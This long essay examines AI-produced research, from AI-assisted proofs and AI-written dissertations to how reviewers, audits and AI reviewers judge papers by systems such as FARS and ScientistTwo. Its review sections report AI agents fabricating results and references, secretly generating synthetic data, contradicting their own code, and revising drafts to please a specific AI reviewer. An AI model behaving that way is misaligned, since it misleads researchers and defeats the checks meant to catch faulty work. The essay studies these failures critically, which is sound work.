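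Within days, other people began to shorten and explain the proof. The table shows their progress by the end of November. The figures for the shorter Lean versions come from Adrien (2026), *Hypothèse de Riemann*, and those for the written text come from Lausson (2026), *De 17 millions de lignes de code à 43 pages*.

| Version of the proof | Length | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's original, 20 November | 17 million lines of Lean | Certified by the Lean and Mathlib communities |
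| Readable version from Anthropic, 25 November | about 300,000 lines of Lean | Passed several independent checks |
| Compact version from Anthropic, 25 November | about 76,000 lines of Lean | Passed several independent checks |
| Text written with Gemini, reported 30 November | 43 pages of ordinary mathematics | No mathematician had reviewed it |

The version Anthropic's researchers designed for readability is about four times as long as the compact one. Cutting unnecessary steps makes a proof easier to read, but beyond some point a reader needs more explanation.

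The 43-page text, which a Google employee posted online, would be a remarkable achievement if it is right. But Lean has checked only the code, so somebody has to confirm that the text describes the same argument. In OpenAI's written report on the fluid equations, the argument differed from the one in the code.

Another way to help readers is to map the proof without rewriting it. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and links them to the code. Its outline of the argument is short enough to follow:

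1. A very long construction from modern number theory shows that certain sums over the prime numbers cannot grow too large on selected stretches of the number line.
2. Any zero of the zeta function to the right of the critical line would force these sums to break that limit, so there are none.
3. The remaining zeros are symmetric about the critical line, so there are none to the left of it either.

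Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. A specialist can tell from this outline where to look for the new ideas, which is not clear from 17 million lines of code. The specialist still has to extract those ideas.

### Why the quasi-Riemann proof was easier to use

OpenAI announced its proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis on 6 October 2026. Less than two weeks later, Quanta Magazine reported that human experts had made sense of it, unlike other recent AI proofs. They could already describe how it worked and why the result mattered, though they were still working out its consequences.

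The proof was probably easier to understand because its ideas were already familiar to specialists. Radziwiłł and Dunn, whose techniques it used, were available and had good reason to read it. A proof that connects several distant fields may have no such readers, because each specialist knows only part of the material. The importance of the result also drew attention to the proof, but OpenAI released hundreds of other papers on the same day, and there are not enough specialists to give each one this much attention.

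Tao uses the word "digested" for how far people have understood a proof, and ranks three AI-assisted results from November on this scale. The most digested concerns the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and has a paper that people can read. The Navier–Stokes proof is second. It has a clear strategy but still needs a properly written paper. The Riemann proof is last, but unlike a result from an agent that worked alone, it has a human author who, Tao notes, can help to explain it.

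### Whether the explanation can wait

One could object that none of this matters much, because somebody else can write the explanation later. The Riemann proof supports this. Alpöge expected the argument to become much simpler, probably very soon, and the first shortened versions appeared five days after the original. Other researchers can also use the theorem before they understand its proof. Number theorists have proved many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those results now hold without the assumption.

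They can't yet use the methods on other problems. Tao argued in September, before the proofs about fluid equations appeared, that finding methods with other uses was the main reason to work on these equations. Engineers and weather forecasters already have good ways to simulate fluids, and a proof about singularities would hardly change them. Tao worried that a mostly AI-generated solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Once a famous problem has an official answer, fewer people may spend years looking for a proof they can learn from.

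In *This is normal bad work*, Sophie Huiberts (2026) thinks that whoever proves a theorem also has a duty to explain it, which includes saying which steps are new and which are well known. Journals send back papers that don't do this, and Huiberts criticises OpenAI's October papers for not attributing ideas properly. Identifying the new steps matters because a reader who doesn't know which three pages out of 200 contain the new idea has to study all of them with equal care.

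Leaving the explanation to AI can also take experts a lot of time. When Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI heavily in their earlier work on fluid equations, they spent weeks getting the arguments into an acceptable form, according to Tao. Better models may reduce this effort. The 43-page text will be an early test if specialists review it.

The objection is much weaker for an empirical thesis. A Lean proof can be explained later because the kernel has already checked the reasoning. In most other fields, people find out whether the reasoning works by writing out the argument. For example, an author who has to explain why each hip patient in the control group missed physiotherapy may notice that most of them couldn't stand. If the agent hands over only a table of results and a conclusion, the person who later writes the thesis may be unable to work out why it chose those controls. It is therefore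 safer for the agent to record its reasons as it makes each decision, even if someone else will write the final text.

### AI writing in human dissertations

Many doctoral students already use AI to write. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) ran a commercial AI detector on the dissertation abstracts of about 226,000 people who earned US doctorates in STEM fields between 2019 and May 2026. They also ran it on a sample of full texts to confirm that the abstracts were representative. They found AI writing in none of the dissertations from before 2023 and in 29% of those filed in 2026. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI, so more than four in five of those with AI writing did not mention it.

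The detector responds to wording, so the 29% figure does not measure how much of the research AI did. A student who spent five years in a laboratory and had a model polish the text counts the same as one who delegated the whole project. The detector would also miss a student who had an agent do all the analysis and then wrote it up unaided. Most of these students must have begun their research before agents could do much of it. AI writing is also more common among students from non-English-speaking countries, which suggests that many of them use it for help with the language.

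Gross and colleagues are more concerned about what students lose when they don't write. They argue that people often discover errors in their logic and method when they have to state their ideas precisely. Graduates whose dissertations contained AI writing were less likely to go into academic research, and more likely to go into industry, than others from the same programme and year. But students who already planned to leave academia may have put less effort into the text, so this does not show that AI writing weakened their training.

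Gross and colleagues' own paper is a good example of why AI-written text is weak evidence of who did the research. They disclose that Claude Fable 5.1 drafted parts of the discussion and data appendix, which they then substantially revised, but they designed the study and collected the data themselves.

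## Judging the finished work

Someone has to judge whether an agent's finished research is correct, new and worth having. AI-written papers have passed peer review at a workshop and at a leading conference, and in September 2026 human reviewers rated one system's papers about as highly as accepted human-written papers. These successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because reviewers who read only the text miss many serious errors, and a developer can submit many papers and publicise only the ones that get in. Checking a paper against its code and data reveals much more, but few reviewers have time to do it.

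| Method | What the judge sees | What the judge can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blind peer review | The paper without its authors' names | Faults in the code or data, and the papers the developer threw away |
| AI reviewer | Usually only the paper | Invented results in a well-written text |
| Audit of code and data | The paper, the program, its logs and its raw output | A pointless question, or data that were misleading from the start |
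| Oral examination | The candidate's answers | Errors that neither the candidate nor the examiners know about |

People who have already answered the same question, like the graders of the six-day projects, can judge a paper more thoroughly, but few papers have such readers.

### What peer reviewers catch

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS tested its reviewing by giving the same papers to two separate committees. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but does not expect them to verify every line.

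Medical journals have tested reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts. Gusev and Bernal Neira list three such trials. In one, 221 reviewers found an average of two of the eight planted weaknesses, and 16% of the reviewers found none. In another, 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In the third, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors, and short training courses helped only a little.

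These trials are old and used human manuscripts, but AI-written papers are unlikely to be easier to review. A reviewer can notice an odd control group by reading a paper, but can't tell from the text whether a program skipped some of its planned runs or an agent made up an uncertainty.

### The AI Scientist and Zochi

The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI developed with university researchers, produced the first fully AI-written paper to pass peer review. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works. The user names a branch of machine learning, and the system lists ideas with experimental plans, then discards those that closely resemble papers in a literature database.

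It improves its code by tree search, which means trying several versions of a program, keeping the best and branching again from that one. It does this in four stages: getting a first version to work, tuning the settings, running the main experiments, and removing parts of the method one at a time to see what each contributes. It takes notes after each experiment, uses them to fill in a conference template section by section, and searches for suitable citations in 20 rounds. An AI reviewer then scores the paper.

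In 2025 the team submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR, another major machine learning conference, with the organisers' permission. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were AI-written, but not which ones. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The other two scored too low to be accepted.

This workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each of the three papers had had a 70% chance of acceptance, there would have been a 22% chance that at most one got in. The result is therefore compatible with the system writing average workshop papers, but also with it writing much worse ones. If each paper had only a 25% chance, at least one would still get in 58% of the time.

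The three papers were not typical of the system's output either, because people picked the most promising results at each stage. They checked whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code implemented it correctly, and whether the formatting was right. Nobody edited the papers, but people did make checks that a doctoral student would have to make alone. The team's own researchers judged one paper good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference. The system's models are long out of date.

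Zochi, a system from the company Intology, reached a higher standard that year when ACL, a leading conference on language technology, accepted one of its papers for the main proceedings. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* notes that people helped prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and took part in the rebuttal, the written reply to reviewers' criticisms. The rebuttal is the part of conference review most like a thesis defence, so the paper's acceptance does not show that Zochi could have defended its work alone.

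### Counting the rejected papers

Suppose a system writes poor papers, each with a 10% chance of acceptance, and its developer submits twenty. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one acceptance is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

The developer should expect about two acceptances and can truthfully announce that a conference accepted an AI-written paper. A reader who doesn't know how many papers the developer submitted can't tell this system from one that succeeds on its first attempt.

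A poor paper could plausibly have a 10% chance of acceptance. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, one committee of human reviewers accepted 17% of the papers that the other committee rejected, according to figures cited by Yamada and colleagues.

The best remedy is to publish everything a system produces. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a system that their company, Analemma, ran for 417 hours in early 2026. It started with nine suggested topics in AI, was free to explore others, and wrote 166 papers at an average cost of about $1,120. The company released all the papers, along with the code and logs. Then 55 volunteers with reviewing experience wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers.

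The papers averaged 3.2 out of 10, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance, and no reviewer gave a paper more than 6. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviews, two reached the threshold. If the company had released only those two, FARS would have looked like a system that writes acceptable conference papers. Reviewers most often criticized the experiments, in 93% of reviews, often because they covered too few datasets or settings to support the main claim.

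### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can score hundreds of papers in the time a person takes to read one. Yamada and colleagues tested theirs on ICLR papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer would accept and the share of rejected papers that it would reject. The AI reviewer scored 66%, the same as human reviewers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

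However, the two kinds of reviewer tend to make opposite mistakes. The AI reviewer wrongly rejected 17% of good papers and wrongly accepted 52% of bad ones. For human reviewers, the figures were 52% and 17%. This difference matters when most papers are bad. Suppose only 10 of 100 AI-written papers deserve acceptance. The AI reviewer would accept about 8 good papers and 47 bad ones, so only 15% of its acceptances would be deserved. Human reviewers would accept about 5 good papers and 15 bad ones, so only about a quarter of theirs would be.

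The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which several projects use to compare systems, is also lenient. It gave the FARS papers an average of 5.0, compared with the volunteers' 3.2. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, tested it on 200 human-written papers submitted to ICLR 2025. It gave accepted papers an average of 5.59 and rejected papers 5.34. Zhang and colleagues also read the AI reviews and judged that 76% of those for accepted papers and 52% of those for rejected papers amounted to acceptances.

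Human reviewers' scores differed much more, at 6.54 and 5.02, but this comparison favours the humans because the conference based its decisions partly on their scores. The AI reviewer's verdict still adds little information, since a favourable review raises a 32% chance of acceptance at ICLR to only about 41%.

Authors can also write papers to exploit AI reviewers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of deliberately fabricated papers, depending on the set-up. It cites another in which rewording a paper without changing its content changed its score. Adding more AI reviewers may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about two independent votes.

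In *MLReplicate*, a study by Gaddipati and colleagues, 10 of 37 manuscripts from autonomous research systems passed automated review, but people who read the accepted manuscripts found fabricated or unsupported claims. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) explains that the systems had to reproduce outstanding papers from ICML, a major machine learning conference. The correct results were therefore already public, which makes fabrication easier to detect than in new research. An automated reviewer that missed these claims would probably do worse on a paper with no published results to check against.

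### ScientistTwo's 86 papers

The strongest reported results for a system that writes empirical papers come from Google. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had their system look for better methods for 107 problems from papers at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. It beat the published result on 86 of them. The average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains raise the average. A test on 33 of the problems took two to three days and about $3,800 per problem.

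ScientistTwo lists the limitations of the published method, proposes fixes and tests them on a small part of the benchmark. It then tests the promising ones on the full benchmark and uses the results to suggest better versions. It selects the best, tests what each component contributes and writes a paper. ScholarPeer, an AI reviewer, then criticises the draft, and other agents run extra experiments in response.

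ScholarPeer accepted 92% of the 86 papers, which is not surprising, since the system revises its drafts to satisfy ScholarPeer. The Stanford reviewer, which had no part in the system's development, accepted 62 papers (72%). That is 58% of the original 107 problems if the 21 without a paper count as failures.

A test on 49 papers shows the effect of revising for one particular reviewer. After one round of review and revision, acceptances rose from 23 to 39 with ScholarPeer and from 24 to 36 with the Stanford reviewer, so this round seems to have improved the papers. After a second round, acceptances rose to 46 with ScholarPeer but fell slightly, to 34, with the Stanford reviewer, so the later changes probably helped only with ScholarPeer.

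Human ratings are better evidence. Nine experienced reviewers compared 33 of the papers with accepted human papers and rated the two groups equal overall. They preferred the AI papers' choice of comparisons and benchmarks, and slightly preferred the human papers' methods. Nam and colleagues organised this comparison themselves. They acknowledge that ScientistTwo's papers do not consistently reach the level of those that conferences select for special presentation.

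These problems were only partly open-ended. ScientistTwo had to invent a method, but each problem came from a successful paper that had shown the question was worth asking and supplied the code, the data and the measure of success. The agents that failed at the six-day projects also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which ScientistTwo uses for its coding. The two tests differ too much for a controlled comparison, but they suggest that an older model can do publishable work when it has a score to improve and a scaffold that makes it keep trying.

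Nam and colleagues also audited 50 of the papers. The reported scores were reproducible in all of them, but one solution broke the rules of its task, 19 of 1,840 references were invented, and 11 papers did not accurately describe their own code. Additional agents then removed the rule-breaking solution, corrected the references and rewrote the inaccurate descriptions, after which all 49 remaining papers passed.

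These repairs are useful to readers, but a perfect score means less when agents have just fixed the faults that the audit checks for. Some of the system's developers also helped create both the audit and ScholarPeer. The audit does not cover every fault, either. If a system tries many ideas on a benchmark and reports the best score on that same benchmark, some of the gain may be luck, and rerunning the code would reproduce the score without revealing this.

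### What reviewers find in the code and data

Zhang and colleagues built a simple scaffold called ResearchArena to find out how much reviewers miss when they see only the text. In a study published in May 2026, they had three agents each write three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 papers in all. The Stanford reviewer scored the text. Then the three agents reviewed every paper with access to the code, logs and results, and the researchers checked the papers against these files by hand.

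| Agent and model | Score from text alone | Score with code and data | Papers that contradict their own files | Papers with false references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code, Kimi K2.5 | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

When reviewers saw only the text, Claude Code's papers scored about as well as the average human submission to ICLR. Its lead over Codex nearly disappeared when reviewers could also see the files. Part of the drop may be due to the change of reviewers, since the second group could have been stricter regardless of what it saw. People confirmed the contradictions between the papers and the files, so those findings don't depend on how strict the reviewers were. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

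Codex rarely misreported anything, but 41% of its papers rested on too little evidence, such as a single small dataset. An auditor who checked only whether the numbers matched would pass these papers. Giving Codex much more computing power brought no consistent improvement.

Other studies also found that access to the files matters. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for hidden faults in AI research systems, such as badly chosen benchmarks and leakage of test data into training. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports that on a balanced set of cases, where guessing would score 50%, their audits were right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript and 81.5% with the workflow records as well. The reviewers of the FARS papers, who also had the files, reported integrity problems in 28% of them.

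Access to the files helps little if reviewers don't know where to look. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted errors into a report so that it misrepresented the code or the logs. People given the report and the code found an average of 0.25 errors, while those who could also question AI audit agents about the full research record found 3.5. The published averages are all multiples of 0.25, which suggests groups of about four people, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the difference is large.

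Auditors should also ask where the data came from. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes a test in which some tasks lacked the data they needed, and the honest response was to say so. All seven models generated synthetic data instead, and differed only in whether they disclosed it. With less pressure to finish, models hid the substitution much less often, but they still made it.

### The review backlog

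FARS finished a paper every two and a half hours. Its 55 reviewers then took three weeks to write about two reviews per paper, and left 26 papers unreviewed. At its earlier pace, FARS could have written over 200 more papers in that time.

Individual researchers have a milder version of this problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, conducted by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Among those who say that AI saves them time, 46% spend over a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's work. Most of them still save time overall, at least by their own estimate. The burden is worse for journals and conferences, which receive more papers but don't get more reviewers. Researchers who appear to use generative AI post between 36% and 60% more preprints, according to early measurements collected by Gusev and Bernal Neira.

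Some reviewers have responded by delegating their reviews to AI too. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. If AI reviewers are as lenient as the ones tested so far, they will let more weak papers through just as the number of weak papers grows.

AI could help more by checking files than by giving scores. In one study that Gusev and Bernal Neira describe, an agent tried to reproduce calculations from 111 published physics papers and raised substantive concerns about two fifths of them, approximately. In another, automated checkers that could read the logs found nearly all planted execution failures but were worse at noticing when a paper and its code disagreed. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that conferences run the submitted code themselves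 and show reviewers the output before they read the authors' account. People could then spend their time judging whether the experiment answers the question.

### An oral defence for an AI system

None of the projects described here put its system through an oral defence, and it is unclear whether anyone has. The closest equivalents are ScientistTwo's simulated rebuttals, in which agents answer an AI reviewer with new experiments, and DiscoveryAgent's audit agents, which answer people's questions about the research record.

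A defence would be easy to arrange, but the answers would be hard to interpret. A human candidate remembers the work, whereas an agent that has gone through many rounds of compaction may have lost the reasons for its early decisions, and a new copy of the model never had them. Either can read the logs and give a plausible explanation. Examiners should therefore ask questions whose answers they can check. In the invented hip surgery study, they could ask why the agent excluded 60 patients, then look for the log entry from the day it did so. They could also ask what result would have changed the conclusion, and have the agent run that analysis while they wait.

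If a person submits an AI-written thesis, the examiners can question that person about it. The answers would show whether the candidate understands the work, which matters for awarding a degree, but not whether the work is correct, because a candidate can defend a number without knowing that an AI agent made it up.

### A checklist for a claimed autonomous paper

*Autonomous Research Agents* observes that evaluations of AI research systems seldom measure the hidden human labour behind a paper, or its true computing cost. A reader can ask about both, along with the other points that announcements tend to omit:

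1. **Question:** Who chose it, and did it come with data, code or a score to beat?
2. **System:** Which model and scaffold did the work, in which month and at what cost?
3. **Human share:** What did people do after the starting instruction? Choosing among drafts, editing and answering reviewers all count.
4. **Attempts:** How many papers did the system start, finish and submit? If the developer won't say, an acceptance is one success among an unknown number of tries.
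5. **Judges:** What share of submissions does the venue accept? If the judge was an AI reviewer, did the system use the same one to revise its drafts?
6. **Files:** Are the code, data and logs available? Without them, the results are unconfirmed.
7. **Numbers and references:** Do three of the main results match the raw output, and do five randomly chosen references exist and support the text? Are any of the data synthetic?
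8. **Method:** Does the code run the method and all the comparisons that the paper describes?
9. **Selection of results:** How many versions did the system try, and did it test the winner on data it had not used to choose it?
10. **Strength of the test:** What result would have counted against the conclusion, and was the experiment large enough to find it?
11. **Defence:** Can the system, or the person who submitted the paper, explain the main decisions in a way that matches the logs?

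## Why research judgment lags behind skill

Research judgment is the ability to tell which questions, methods and results are worth pursuing, and when to give one up. AI systems have less of it than one would expect from their technical skill. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared the newest models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Few political scientists would meet that standard either, but the result shows that the models are further along in designing studies than in choosing questions.

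The same gap appears in machine learning. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, agents must invent a training technique that improves a model as much as one from a recent paper they have never seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing.

Several explanations are plausible, and they lead to different expectations about whether the next few models will close the gap.

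### What reinforcement learning rewards

Language models first learn to predict text. Reinforcement learning then trains them to complete tasks. A common version works like this:

1. The model receives a task that a program can score, such as a coding problem with tests.
2. It makes several separate attempts, say eight.
3. The program gives each attempt 1 point if it passes and 0 if it fails.
4. The training software subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. If two of the eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25.
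5. The software adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in the positive attempts more likely and those in the negative attempts less likely.
6. The process repeats with thousands of other tasks.

The model can learn without being shown solutions, as long as it occasionally succeeds and the program can detect when it does. If all eight attempts fail, every number in step 4 is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

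This process works poorly for choosing a research direction, because someone has to pursue the direction to learn whether it was good. The agents in the shadow evaluations had six days and $3,000 for each project. Eight attempts at one question would cost up to $24,000 and produce eight papers for experts to grade. Ten thousand questions, at eight attempts each, would cost up to $240 million and produce 80,000 papers.

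The score for a whole project would also be a poor guide to which decisions were good. An agent might choose an excellent question and then fail because of a bug on the fourth day. Training on that score would make every choice in the attempt less likely, including the choice of question.

If this is the main cause, agents should do well on tasks that can be scored quickly and badly on tasks that can't, regardless of length. Much of the evidence fits this prediction. OpenAI's agents worked productively on the fluid equations for 88 hours, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* lists an experiment in which agents beat the human record for training a small language model quickly. The agent working on personalities, by contrast, stopped exploring after five hours. Training may also explain why agents write up work they have identified as inadequate, since an attempt that submits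 nothing presumably scores zero and submitting something can't score lower.

Two results don't fit this explanation well. InnovationEval had a measurable target, but the agents still fell far short of it. An agent can learn from a score that an idea failed, but it still has to think of a better one. No program can easily score the design of a political science study, yet the newest models are good at designing them. Either some judgment carries over from checkable tasks, or companies have found ways to reward it. The lack of a quick score therefore seems to slow models in learning judgment, but not to stop them.

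### Learning that ends with the project

A doctoral student who spends four months on a failed approach will choose the next one differently. A language model can carry that lesson forward only in its context window and its notes. It can note that a method failed on 40 examples, but a feeling for what sort of idea tends to fail is much harder to write down.

Kucharski similarly argues that people take exams as part of learning, to consolidate what they know before the next step, whereas a model does not improve by taking a benchmark.

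If this were the main obstacle, an agent's choices would not improve during a project, and extra time would help little. Lee and colleagues did find that longer runs scored no better than shorter ones, and the models in Epoch AI's board game test played no better after 30 attempts. But the agents in the shadow evaluations made their worst decisions within 14 hours, too early for a student to have learned much from the project either. At that stage a student relies on judgment from previous projects and a model relies on its training, so what the training contained still has to explain the agents' poor decisions.

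Claude's work on the zeta function is also evidence against it, since Claude found its proof after 650 failed ideas without any change to its weights. Notes and a context window were enough, perhaps because quick numerical checks kept ruling out bad ideas.

A company can also train its next model on the records of earlier projects. This is slower than a student's learning, but every copy of the new model starts with the lesson, which each new student has to learn from scratch. One could test how much this matters by training one of two copies of a model on a project's logs and asking both to choose the next experiment. If the trained copy chose no better, the model would be lacking something other than project experience.

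### What papers leave out

Suppose a researcher tries ten ideas and publishes the one that works. The paper leaves out the nine failures, so a model trained on it has little chance to learn what a promising idea looks like just before it fails. Papers also leave out know-how that insiders find too obvious or too vague to write down, such as which readings from an instrument to distrust. Students learn it by working beside someone experienced who tells them when they are wasting their time.

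On this view, models should know the facts but have trouble recognising which ones matter. Reilly and colleagues found this when they asked models to choose a laboratory's next experiment. Often the models needed only a one-sentence hint, of the kind a good supervisor gives all the time. Bao and colleagues' finding that models almost never predict the absence of an effect also fits, since only 0.8% of the papers in their study did so.

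Some older evidence comes from Kucharski, who by early 2025 had seen a growing number of PhD applications with project proposals copied from ChatGPT. These proposals ranked among the weakest, with generic statements, unoriginal ideas and poorly chosen references. The applicants presumably put little effort into their prompts, so the poor quality may be due as much to them as to the model.

However, mathematicians also leave failed attempts out of their papers, and AI does best in mathematics. A model can generate its own failed attempts there by trying thousands of proofs and checking which ones work. The lack of published failures should therefore matter most where each attempt is slow or expensive, as in a laboratory or an archive.

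AI companies now have unusually good records of this kind. OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. In many of those interventions, an experienced researcher was presumably correcting a less experienced one in writing. A company that trained on these records could teach a model some of what students learn as apprentices. Historians and ecologists rarely leave such detailed logs, so models' judgment in those fields may improve later.

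### Whether the tests underrate the models

The models may have better judgment than the tests show, because the scaffolds are poor, the deadlines are short, or outsiders cannot use the best models. If so, the same model should do much better in a better setting. ScientistTwo is some evidence for this. It produced publishable work with the model that failed the shadow evaluations, although it started from a known problem with a score to improve.

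Direct tests mostly suggest that the agents' failures did not come from their scaffolds or a lack of resources. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly every failure when run in its own scaffold, and the agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 left much of their budget unspent. Zhang and colleagues also concluded that computing power was not the bottleneck for their agents.

AI companies have few of these limitations. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 of AI a day, over seven times the budget of an entire six-day project. Yet people at OpenAI still judge which ideas and results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR similarly concluded that AI at Anthropic could not at the time contribute anything very important on its own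 to the central parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that this might soon change. Poor test conditions can explain some low scores, but not why companies with the best models still rely on people for these decisions.

### A lag that each release shortens

There may also be no special barrier. Judgment could have started at a lower level than technical skill and be improving with each model, some months behind.

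In Lee and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra met more of the scientists' conditions than older models did. Hall and Myers cite a more optimistic analysis, which finds that AI's "experimental research taste" exceeds that of human experts and has doubled every three months since late 2025. That would be slightly faster than time horizons on checkable tasks have grown. Their own test is less favourable, but the two results need not conflict, because a model may be good at choosing the next experiment towards a goal without being good at choosing the goal.

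This explanation is hard to disprove because any failure can count as part of the lag. Testing it requires repeating the same evaluation with each generation of models. If authors keep giving agents' papers 1 or 2 out of 6 while time horizons double several more times, the lag is growing and something more specific must be wrong.

Judgment probably improves more slowly than technical skill because it is much harder to reward in training, and it probably improves slowest in fields where nobody records the failures. If so, progress depends on finding a good way to score judgment.

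### Using a model's criticism to train it

The model's own opinion is one candidate for such a score. People often recognise good work that they could not have produced, and models can do this to some extent. For example, the AI reviews in the shadow evaluations were often right about a draft's flaws.

Models are worse at ranking ideas than at finding faults. The AI judges in Bao and colleagues' study never had a correlation above 0.35 with scientists' ratings. Suppose such a judge picks the best of ten ideas, and both sets of ratings follow a bell curve. The expected quality of its choice is

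$$0.35 \times 1.54 \approx 0.54$$

standard deviations above average, where 1.54 is what a perfect judge would achieve. Even if the weak judge chose from 100 ideas, its choice would be only about as good as a perfect judge's choice from three.

Training against a weak judge can also make matters worse, because the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. ScientistTwo's second round of revisions seems to have had a similar effect without any training.

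Rewarding an agent for answering criticism has a similar problem. The TabPFN agent's reviewer objected that six failed statistics don't prove that every statistic will fail. The agent could meet this objection by testing many more statistics or by making a smaller claim. Making a smaller claim takes far less work, so a reward for removing objections would probably train agents to weaken their claims, which they already do too readily.

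Training on scientists' preferences can produce a better judge, as Bao and colleagues showed with a small model. But Si and colleagues found that experts' opinions of a proposal are a poor guide to how the project will turn out, so a model that copied those opinions perfectly would also copy their mistakes.

Training on finished experiments may be more promising. A company could hide the results, ask the model which of two designs worked better and score the answer immediately. The model would learn to predict results, which is a large part of judgment, but it would not learn whether a result matters. The training could also use only experiments that somebody had chosen to run.

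### What METR found at Anthropic

The most optimistic recent forecasts depend heavily on one investigation by METR. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The estimate of 1.9 times comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and that the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it.

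Outsiders can't check the evidence that Anthropic redacted, and METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment, but Anthropic had an interest in how the findings looked. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, as Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

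A doubling of research progress does not by itself show that AI has good judgment, because AI could speed up research by doing only the engineering. How much researchers could still be deciding without AI's help depends on how much faster they now work. Cotra (2026) estimates this speedup in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training compute. Let $s$ and $c$ be their contributions to the old rate of progress. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, doubling the total means that methods must improve faster by a factor of

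$$\frac{2(s+c)-c}{s} = 2+\frac{c}{s}$$

Cotra estimates this at about 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to a $c$ between half of $s$ and all of $s$. Cotra then uses a wider range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If only labour changes, speeding up progress by a factor of 2 to 3 takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

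If AI speeds up research labour tenfold, so that ten days' work takes one, at most a tenth of the original work can be going without any help from AI. Either judgment takes up very little of a researcher's time, or AI already helps with it, or the estimate is too high. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the first two steps give a labour speed-up of only about three, and up to a third of the work could be unaided. The public evidence is compatible with both speed-ups.

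Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of its evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the bottleneck. If judgment is one of them, benchmark scores may not be much help in predicting the bottleneck.

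### Forecasts for an automated researcher

In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes it as a system that handles entire research projects autonomously, and Fortune (2026) adds that it could set its own research questions. OpenAI itself described the researcher in September as working under human supervision, so the company could declare success while people still reject some of the system's research questions.

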